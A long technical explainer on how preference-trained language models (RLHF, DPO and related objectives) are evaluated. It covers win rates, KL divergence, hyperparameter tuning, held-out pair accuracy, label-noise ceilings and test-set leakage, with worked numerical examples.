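# Evaluating preference-trained language models, and how the evaluations fail

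## What preference training does and what an evaluation has to show

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text in a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, after which it can follow instructions reasonably well. Preference training then shifts the model towards answers that people like better, using judgments about which of two answers is better. These methods are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some involve no reinforcement learning and many teams take their feedback from other language models.

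*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces preference training back to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version for language models. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, trained a second model to predict the picks, and tuned a language model to write text that this second model scored highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied much the same method to GPT-3 on a far broader range of tasks, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT.

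An evaluation of a preference-trained model has to show whether its answers got better. But the easiest measurements to collect use text the model didn't write, and a model can score well on them while its own output is unreadable. Understanding how this can happen requires some knowledge of what the training changes.

### One preference pair

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a labeller preferred. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France. Of two responses adapted from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, one is just "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. If the labeller picks the longer response, it becomes the chosen response and the shorter one becomes the rejected response.

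"Chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. Both responses may be correct, or the labeller may have picked the less bad of two wrong ones. The label may also omit how strong the preference was. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Each rating was then reduced to a binary label, which removed the difference between "slightly better" and "far better".

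Preference pairs can also come from rankings or from programs. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To build a pair with a program, a developer can take a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase, sample one response with the lowercase instruction and one without it, and use a few lines of code to check which response follows it.

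Human labels are noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so in more than a quarter of comparisons a second labeller would have chosen the response the first rejected. A model that reproduced every label in such a data set would have learned some choices that depended on which labeller happened to judge the comparison.

### From choices to scores

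Training needs a number to push up. The standard way of getting one out of choices is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response A a score r(A) and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

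Only the difference matters here. Add five points to both Paris answers and every prediction stays the same, so no amount of preference data could reveal whether the five points are there. The shift can also be a different one for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two scoring functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They show that equivalent functions predict the same choices, and also lead to the same best policy under the training objective described below. (The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

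Developers set the overall zero point of the scores by hand. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero. The scores for each prompt can still be offset by a different constant, so a score of 2.1 on one prompt and 0.4 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. Two models' scores on the same prompt, from the same scorer, are comparable because the constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

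Bradley–Terry is also a strong assumption about people. If they prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025, *Preference learning made easy*). Real preferences depend on context and framing, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Training with a reward model

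The older of the two main training routes begins by fitting a separate model, called a reward model, to labellers' choices between responses. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned GPT-3, removed its final layer and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and response. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over pairs of responses, a loss that is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Their reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data the models had not trained on, which is not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves.

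Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved:

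KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] over responses y that π writes.

A language model assigns a response a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the text so far. To estimate the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, evaluators sample responses from the policy, add up each response's token log-probabilities under both models, subtract the starting model's total from the policy's, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 5 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, since e^5 is about 148. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Longer responses tend to have larger totals because every token can contribute. The divergence does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A model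 that has become clearer and a model that has become stuck on one phrase can both have a divergence of 10 nats from the starting model.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from narrowing to a few high-scoring answers. If the penalty is too weak, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is known as overoptimization.

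### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the penalized objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward and got

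r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is hopeless to compute, since it involves a sum over all possible responses. But Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to one prompt, and there the term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from four log-probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] )

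The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. Their difference is the margin, and σ turns β times the margin into the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the label. β also controls how far the policy can drift from the reference model; Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, describes a larger β as keeping the two closer.

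Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the long answer in the Paris pair a log-probability of −30 and the short one −4. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the long answer is at −28 and the short one at −7, so the margin is 2 − (−3) = 5 and the loss has fallen to 0.47. If the long answer had dropped to −33 and the short one to −12, the margin would still be −3 − (−8) = 5 and the loss 0.47, but the chosen response, the long one, would be less likely than before training. This is called likelihood displacement. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability lost by both responses would go to other texts, which no labeller has looked at.

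Each DPO update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Because both pushes act on the same network and the loss depends only on the margin, both log-probabilities can still fall, as in the second set of numbers. The two pushes share a weight that shrinks once the pair has a comfortable margin in the right direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so unlike a reinforcement learning run, it produces no text from the policy that someone could read during training. A DPO run can therefore finish with a healthy loss curve before anyone has seen a sentence from the model.

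### Two conditions and three ways to measure them

Suppose a team wants to know whether labels from a language model can replace labels from people. It trains the same starting model twice with DPO, using the same prompts, response pairs and settings. People label the pairs in condition A, and a language model labels them in condition B. The conditions differ only in these labels. Three measures are commonly used to compare the two trained models.

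| Measure | Text under test | Scorer | Does the trained model write anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out preference pairs | Two prewritten responses, kept out of training | The trained model's own probabilities, checked against the label | No |
| Reward-model score | A response from the trained model | A reward model | Yes |
| Pairwise comparison of outputs | Two responses to one prompt, one from each model | Human raters, or a language model acting as judge | Yes |

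Testing on held-out pairs takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, because it only calculates probabilities for existing text. But the trained model might almost never write either response in a pair. Zhang and Ranganath therefore object that the measure weights responses without regard to how often the model produces them.

A reward-model score measures the model's own text, but it is only as reliable as the reward model, and it needs to be read alongside the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues ran a controlled test in which the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, which is not available outside such a set-up. They plotted reward against KL divergence across 22 training runs, because a slightly higher reward is not necessarily an improvement if the KL is much larger.

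The win rate of model A against model B is the probability that the judge prefers A's response to B's, averaged over prompts and over the responses each model writes. An evaluator estimates it from pairwise comparisons, by drawing a response from each model for every test prompt and counting how often the judge prefers A's. The win rate depends on the opponent as well as the model. For example, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt in 71%. It also depends on the judge and the prompts, so a win rate means little unless the opponent, judge and prompts are reported with it.

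### Three questions that get mixed up

Held-out pairs give direct evidence of whether the model has learned the labels. Suppose the team tests both models on new pairs with human labels, and condition A's model agrees with 72% of the labels and condition B's with 65%. Model A has evidently learned something from the human labels about what these people choose. But some lead was to be expected, because A trained on labels from the same source as the test.

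The team cannot tell from the 72% whether the model writes better answers. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a better DPO loss does not guarantee a better win rate, and the Paris numbers above illustrate a likely reason. The team has to sample responses and have a person or an automated judge compare them. It may find that most of model A's responses are a single phrase repeated, which would mean that A writes far worse even though it has learned the labels better.

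A measure alone cannot show that the factor a team varied caused a difference in results. That depends on how the team set up the runs. In their summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues started DPO and PPO from the same fine-tuned model. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Because both methods started from the same model, it is reasonable to credit the training method with at least part of the difference. Their dialogue experiment lacked this control. The PPO model came from an outside source, and they could find no prompt or sampling temperature at which it did better than an untuned base model. This result is very little evidence about PPO in general, because it comes from one downloaded model.

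Even when the models share a starting point, one training run per condition is weak evidence. Zhang and Ranganath found that, for methods that optimize win rate directly, how well the optimization went predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. In the running example, model B might win 90% of comparisons because model A's run failed, perhaps at a learning rate that would have worked on a second attempt. The win rate would be correct, but the team would still not know whether a language model's labels can replace people's.

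## Setting up a fair comparison between training conditions

A comparison between training on human labels (condition A) and training on a language model's labels (condition B) can be flawed before anyone scores an output, usually because the runs differ in something besides the labels.

### The starting model and the prompts

Both runs should start from the same checkpoint, the same saved copy of a model's weights. If B starts from a better model, its answers may win even if training on B's labels did not improve it. The KL divergences of A and B would also measure distance from different models, so the team could not compare them.

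Published methods often start training from different kinds of models. ORPO, an alternative to DPO, originally started from a model with no earlier fine-tuning and trained it on good answers and preference pairs at the same time. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, got 14.8% with this recipe on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer and the score is corrected for length. DPO, starting from a fine-tuned model, got 23.4%. When they fine-tuned first and then applied only ORPO's preference loss, ORPO got 24.1%. Comparing only the original recipes would therefore have credited DPO's loss with a lead of more than eight points that came from other differences in training. Changing the starting model alone did not close the gap, since ORPO got just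 13.4% from a fine-tuned model when the researchers left its extra fine-tuning term in the loss.

The test prompts must be absent from all training, including the earlier fine-tuning. A model that has seen a prompt may reproduce a memorized answer, which inflates its score relative to conditions that never saw the prompt. The team also needs a separate set of prompts for choosing settings and checkpoints, because the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports making these choices by win rate against the fine-tuned baseline on held-out prompts, without looking at the AlpacaEval test scores.

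### Equal tuning is more than identical settings

The learning rate and β can affect the results more than whatever the team is studying. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO over a grid of both settings on five sizes of the Qwen3 model. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting beat the worst by about 295 points on the Elo rating scale, equivalent to winning about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, equivalent to winning 73.3%. The worst settings left the model worse than before DPO. If A gets a good setting and B a bad one, the comparison will provide very little evidence about the labels.

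Giving both conditions the same settings doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the best settings can depend on the data. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of their settings with a second preference data set. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the setting that was best on the first data set was the worst of the nine on the second. The data sets differed in more than their labels, so changing only the labels may matter less, but the team running the comparison would have to check.

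Identical settings are even harder to defend when the conditions use different objectives. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the best β ranged from 0.0003 for one objective to 1.0 for another. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a comparison between DPO and a new variant as fair because both used the same starting checkpoint and settings, taken from an earlier DPO recipe. This isolates the effect of changing the loss at one setting, but it doesn't show which method would win if each used its own best setting.

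Equal tuning means giving each condition the same number of trial runs, over a range of settings that suits it, and choosing among them by the same rule. The number of runs matters because a condition with more runs has more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose all settings are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 6 runs will then score about 2.5 points too high on average, and the best of 24 about 3.9, so the condition with 24 runs gains about 1.4 points from luck alone. If the error comes from the choice of prompts, scoring the selected models again on fresh prompts removes this advantage.

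Trial runs can be short. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. The loss on held-out pairs was a much poorer guide. On average, the setting with the lowest loss fell 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst in chat quality, and for the smallest model it was the worst.

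### Sampling settings

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. If the team samples A at 0.3 and B at 1.0, B's answers will contain more odd word choices, and a judge may prefer A for a reason unrelated to the labels. Even a shared temperature may suit one model better, so it's worth repeating the comparison at a second temperature.

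Both conditions should have the same length limit, and it should be long enough for the models to finish their answers. Suppose the limit is 256 tokens, A's answers average 180, and B's would average 300 if they could finish. Most of B's answers are cut off, so the judge marks them down. B would seem to write worse answers than A even if its answers were only longer. Truncating inputs has reversed at least one published result, which is discussed in the section on human raters.

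### Seeds and checkpoints

A random seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the data. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice with DPO, changing only the seed. The two models scored 16.45% and 12.43% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With only one run per condition, the team could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the labels.

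In Li's earlier runs, the software never passed the seed to the component that orders the data, so DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. The resulting standard deviation of zero would have made almost any difference look significant. After a fix, the score was 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61 over three seeds. When repeated runs give exactly the same score, it is more likely that they are copies of one run than that the method is stable.

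The team should also decide which checkpoint to report before seeing any test scores. If it reports the best of five checkpoints for B but the last one for A, B gets five chances at a high score and A gets only one. Reporting the last checkpoint for both avoids this problem, but A and B may still be at different stages of training, and quality may already be falling in one of them.

### Win rate against KL divergence

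Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They compared DPO with IPO, which uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough. They tested seven values of β for each objective and model size, giving 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the data set, in random order.

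For all three objectives, win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak penalties did best after the first quarter of the data, and their win rates then dropped while KL kept growing. The smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to decline almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the starting model at a given β, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC followed a similar pattern on a Gemma 2 model trained on dialogue data. (The formula that the researchers fitted to these curves comes up in the section on overoptimization.)

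Each combination had only one seed, and a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. A dip in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a decline, but the same shape across so many runs is fairly convincing. All the runs used the same learning rate, so they don't show where the decline would start at a different one.

Later work on newer models makes it hard to derive a stopping rule from these results. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results on Llama 3.1 8B with β at 0.003, a very weak penalty. On their main data set, Mahadik and colleagues got their best combined scores for all five Qwen3 sizes at β = 0.01, the lowest value they tried. So a small β doesn't prove overoptimization, and a team has to find out where its own runs start to get worse.

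### Estimating KL from samples

To place a checkpoint on such a curve, the team needs its KL divergence from the starting model. The exact value can't be computed because it is a sum over every possible response, so teams usually estimate it with the mean log-ratio of a sample of responses. This estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose four responses have log-ratios of 12, −3, 7 and 4. The estimate is 5 nats, with a standard error of about 3. With enough responses like the second, the estimate would be negative, even though the true KL divergence can't be.

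*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares two ways of improving on the plain average of log-ratios, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A popular one, due to John Schulman, adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero and keeps each response's contribution from being negative. But a response with a log-ratio of −8 then contributes e^8 − 9, or about 2,972, which can dominate the estimate. The paper shows that this estimator's variance can be unbounded.

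Their estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the results. This removes the randomness from which token the policy drew at that position, leaving only the randomness from the text before it. The estimate is still right on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. It also needs no extra computation, because both models already produce these probabilities when they score a response.

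All of these methods require responses sampled from the unmodified policy, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL on responses sampled at temperature 0.9 from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so their figures are not exact estimates of the policy's divergence. They are probably still useful for comparing models sampled the same way.

### A lead that disappears at matched KL

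Suppose the team has trained models A and B with the same β, learning rate and number of steps. It then measures each model's win rate against the starting model, and adds runs at other values of β to fill in the curves.

| KL from starting model | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 58% | 55% |
| 8 nats | 65% | 61% |
| 16 nats | 68% | 63% (final checkpoint of main run) |
| 32 nats | 59% (final checkpoint of main run) | 54% |

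A leads B by 3 to 5 points at every matched KL value, but B leads by 63% to 59% at the final checkpoints of the main runs. From those checkpoints alone, the team might conclude that the language model's labels are better. A's labels moved the model further in the same number of steps, past the point where its answers were best. If the team had stopped A at 16 nats, it would have had the best model in the table.

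B's final model is better than A's, so a team that had to ship one of the two should ship B's, but it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the labels.

In practice, checkpoints from A and B rarely have the same KL values. The team can interpolate between neighbouring checkpoints, but should compare A and B only over the KL range both have reached. The team also needs several seeds, because a 3-point lead at one KL value is within the noise for an evaluation of a few hundred prompts.

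### Is matching KL arbitrary?

One objection is that good and bad changes can have the same KL divergence. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses (a good answer, a poor one and gibberish), and the starting model gives each a probability of one third. A policy that always writes the good answer and a policy that always writes the gibberish both have a KL divergence of log 3, about 1.1 nats, from the starting model.

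In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length predicted its log-ratio best in the smallest model and in models that had stayed close to the starting point. So when two models are compared at the same low KL, one may have changed mostly in the length of its responses and the other mostly in their content. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the curve of win rate against KL, but quality still declined at high KL.

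Matching conditions on KL rules out one explanation for a difference between them, that one moved further from the reference model, though equal KL does not guarantee equal change. Matching on steps or length is no less arbitrary. Matching steps ignores that some data move a model faster, and matching length can penalize a condition that has learned to give thorough answers. KL at least appears in DPO's derivation, which trades reward against it. The case for matching on KL is weaker for objectives without a reference model.

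The team should therefore also plot win rate against average length and read some responses from both models at the same KL. If A's lead holds at matched KL but disappears at matched length, the team should report that A's labels mainly taught the model to write longer or shorter answers. To decide which model to use, the team can skip the matching and compare each condition's best checkpoint, chosen on prompts that are not in the test.

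### How much of a claimed advantage survives

Papers that introduce new preference objectives usually claim to beat DPO. For example, SimPO, an earlier objective, has two settings that are hard to choose. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces them with a single setting computed from the data and reports superior performance. Controlled comparisons suggest that much of the advantage reported for new objectives comes from tuning.

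Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight objectives using the same two stages, fine-tuning and then preference training, and searched at least six values of β and generally up to four learning rates for each. On summarization with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the objectives had win rates of 90.2% to 92.6% against the reference summaries, and the eighth, ASFT, reached 87.2%. ASFT originally had no β, and adding and tuning one raised its win rate by 43.4 points. Without that change, ASFT would have appeared much worse than the other methods, though it nearly equals them when tuned.

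One difference remained between the four objectives, including DPO, that depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses and the four that push each response up or down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, models trained with the gap-based objectives won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while those trained with the others won 13.5% to 17.3%. Mistral 7B showed the same split, but results at 3 billion parameters were mixed. Within the gap-based group, the differences were about as large as the uncertainty in each score, and the curves of quality against KL overlapped. The tuning was not perfectly equal, because SimPO got only one learning rate in the 8B experiment. SimPO still had the highest Arena-Hard score, so this probably didn't decide the outcome.

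Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of 20 objectives, including DPO, using five seeds per objective, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, no objective was significantly better than DPO, but the experiment could have missed a sizable improvement. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so with five runs each and a similar spread, another objective would need to lead by roughly six points to be significantly better. ORPO led by 4.1 points, which was not significant. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 objectives ended with identical losses under all five seeds, which casts doubt on whether those runs were independent.

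The only significant difference was that SimPO did 11.5 points worse than DPO, and tuning may explain it. SimPO has a second setting, γ, for its target margin. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept γ at half of β, as SimPO's inventors advised, but in Li's listed settings γ is five times β.

The ranking of methods can also change with model size. In Li's main comparison, SimPO trailed DPO by about 10 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led it by 2 at 7 billion, with the same β and γ. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs but, as Li points out, used only one model size, so it could not have revealed such a reversal.

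## Testing on held-out preference pairs

The quickest check of models A and B is whether they agree with the labels on pairs that neither saw in training. For each pair, the team adds up the token log-probabilities of the chosen response, given the prompt, does the same for the rejected response, and then repeats both calculations with the reference model. *MixDPO* (2026) reports the policy's average log-probability lead on human-labelled pairs alongside a win rate, because sampling and judging can make a win rate vary.

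### Three scores for one pair

The four totals can give different results for the same pair. In this invented example, the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 28.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, reference model | −60 | −50 | −10 |
| Log-likelihood, trained policy | −62 | −56 | −6 |
| Change during training | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Trained policy, average per token | −1.55 | −2.00 | +0.45 |

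Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. Here the chosen response's log-likelihood is 6 nats lower, so the pair counts as an error. Length-normalized ranking accuracy compares average log-likelihood per token, and by that measure the pair counts as correct. Reference-adjusted accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response's log-likelihood minus the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. That difference rose from -10 nats to -6, a margin of +4, so the pair also counts as correct by this measure, even though the chosen response is less likely than it was before training.

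The choice of measure can change a model's score greatly. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested a public DPO model, Tulu 2 7B, on preferences derived from Reddit votes. Its ranking accuracy was 23.4%, and its length-normalized accuracy was 45.3%. Longer responses have lower total likelihoods, and labellers often prefer them, so ranking accuracy can be far below 50% for a reason that has little to do with quality.

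Chen and colleagues nevertheless consider ranking accuracy the most important measure in practice, because developers sample from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model, and nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized likelihoods. But reference-adjusted accuracy is probably the most useful for comparing A and B, because they share a starting model and it isolates what training changed. The team should pick a measure before seeing any results, since which model leads might depend on the measure.

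### What an untrained model scores

An untrained policy is identical to its reference model, so all its reference-adjusted margins are zero. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) counts a zero margin as half correct, so the untrained policy scores 50%. If only positive margins counted as correct, it would score 0%.

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the harmlessness pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of labelled conversations. The model then scored 67.0% on held-out harmlessness pairs and 38.1% on helpfulness pairs, so on most of the helpfulness pairs, training had moved it towards the rejected response. After a second round of training, on helpfulness pairs, it scored 61.4% on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness. DPO's reference model in the second round was the model from the end of the first, but the researchers kept the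 original model as the reference for testing. If they had switched to the new reference, both scores would have restarted at 50%, and they could not have seen how much of the first round's effect remained.

Models differ in ranking accuracy before preference training. On HH-RLHF test pairs, Chen and colleagues measured 46.2% for Zephyr 7B before DPO and 46.5% after it. Someone who saw only the second figure might wrongly conclude that DPO had pushed the model's accuracy below chance.

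The size of the margin adds information when accuracy is near its limit. In another experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, accuracy on safety pairs rose only from 95.6% to 95.9% in the second round, while the average margin grew from 14.1 to 16.9. But a few long responses can skew the average. In one HH-RLHF pair that Chen and colleagues print, the chosen response is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability about 458 nats higher. A single pair like this among the 425 test examples that *MixDPO* uses would lower the policy's average lead for chosen responses by about a nat, so the median is worth reporting too.

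### Why the loss can fall without fixing the ranking

DPO's loss depends on the reference-adjusted margin, so it can fall steadily while the policy keeps ranking a pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In the invented pair c is 10, so at β = 0.1 the loss has to reach 0.31, and so far it has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.51. For the VPN pair, it would have to fall to about 10^−20.

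*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) derives a similar condition for ranked lists. The trained policy orders two neighbouring responses correctly if the difference in their learned rewards, divided by β, is at least as large as the reference model's bias towards the worse one.

Even perfect training may leave a pair in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues show that if a share α of people prefer the chosen response, the ideal policy's log-ratio between the two responses is the reference model's log-ratio plus log(α/(1 − α))/β. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.75, the added term is 11 nats, which would put the chosen response in the invented pair ahead by 1 nat. With α at 0.70, the term is 8.5 nats, and the chosen response would stay behind because the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

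In practice, DPO corrects few of the rankings that the reference model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three seeds each. By the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's errors on the training pairs, so the problem was not a failure to generalize.

Chen and colleagues also tested public models on six data sets. Most of the preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, with or without length normalization, except on one synthetic data set, where most models scored roughly 75% to 95%. DPO hardly changed the results. On a set of pairs with four human raters each, it raised Tulu 2's score from 41.9% to 42.1% and Zephyr's from 41.5% to 42.1%.

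Chen and colleagues used the formula above to calculate an idealized accuracy for that set, the score that perfect training would give. They tried five values of β from 0.01 to 10, and Zephyr's idealized accuracy ranged from 90% to 100%. Across the four preference-tuned models, actual accuracy was 19 to 59 points below the median idealized figure. The formula assumes training on the tested pairs themselves, which these models may never have seen. The idealized figures also look too high for large β. Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote as 99.9% agreement, which at β = 10 adds only 0.7 nats, too little to correct most of the pairs that Zephyr's starting model got wrong. A large gap is still likely at a β of 0.1 or below, where the formula allows much bigger shifts, but the gap's exact size is uncertain.

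### The ceiling that noisy labels set

A low accuracy may also be the fault of the labels. Suppose each label matches what most people would prefer with probability q, and the model's pick matches it with probability a. If their errors are independent, the model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With a = 0.90 and q = 0.75, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% measures only 70%. A perfect model would measure 75%.

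Label noise also shrinks the differences between models' measured scores. At q = 0.75, each point of true accuracy adds only half a point to the measured score. Models A and B, which scored 72% and 65%, would then have true accuracies of 94% and 80%. If q were 0.84, their true accuracies would be about 82% and 72%.

The value of q is hard to know. If every pair has the same q, two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implies a q of about 0.84. But pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them are obvious to everyone and the other half are coin tosses. Labellers then agree 75% of the time and no model can expect to beat 75%, yet the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. Telling these cases apart requires several labels per pair.

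The independence assumption can fail too. If labellers often pick the longer response when it is worse, a model trained on their labels can learn to do the same and score above q. This would help A more than B when the test labels come from people.

*TASTE* (2026) estimates a ceiling on accuracy for a different kind of preference, between AI-generated graphic designs. Five raters judged each pair, and a randomly chosen rater matched the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. A predictor that was right on every clear-cut pair and guessed on the ambiguous ones would score about 76.7%. The paper treats scores above 78% as suspect, most likely the result of test data leaking into training or misaligned labels.

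Using the same labels to set the ceiling and score the model can distort the comparison. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by dividing each item's annotators into two groups, one for the ceiling and one for the scoring. If a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the uncertainty, the paper requires checking for leaked labels or a faulty ceiling before calling it superhuman.

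Many models can get similar scores on a test even when a higher score is possible. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models to score HH-RLHF responses from the text alone. All ten had a ROC-AUC below 0.74. ROC-AUC measures how well scores separate two classes, and guessing gets 0.5. With added features such as response length and signs of refusal, the best model reached 0.84, so label noise probably wasn't what kept the text-only models below 0.74.

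### Leakage between training and test pairs

A model can also score too high because its training data included the test pairs or very similar ones. Suppose a fifth of the test pairs leaked into training and the model memorized their labels. If it gets 65% on the rest, it will score 72% overall, enough to account for A's whole lead over B. That score is still below a 75% ceiling, so comparing the two would not reveal the leak.

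*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects a data leak in its earlier version. Kirin tested whether a small classifier could use a frozen language model's internal states to tell which of two HH-RLHF replies a person had preferred. The model, Ouro 2.6B, runs its layers four times for each token. The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear classifier. Each pair had supplied two rows of data, the difference between the two replies' states and the same difference with its sign reversed, and Kirin had split the data by row. The test set therefore contained sign-reversed copies of training rows, which the classifier got right automatically. Accuracy was 61.5% when Kirin split the data by pair and truncated the inputs so that they kept the final replies.

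Leakage can also lower a score. A second classifier, which judged one reply at a time, scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data with the opposite label. The classifier had learned to associate the conversation with the other reply's label, so it tended to give the test reply that label too. With a clean split, it scored 54.9%.

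The first version's headline figure, 95.2% for a larger classifier, was also wrong, because of position bias rather than leakage. Kirin had shuffled the order of the replies during training, but the preferred reply came first in every test pair, and the classifier had learned to favour the first reply. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 64.7%. A policy's log-likelihoods can't have this position bias, because the policy scores each response separately.

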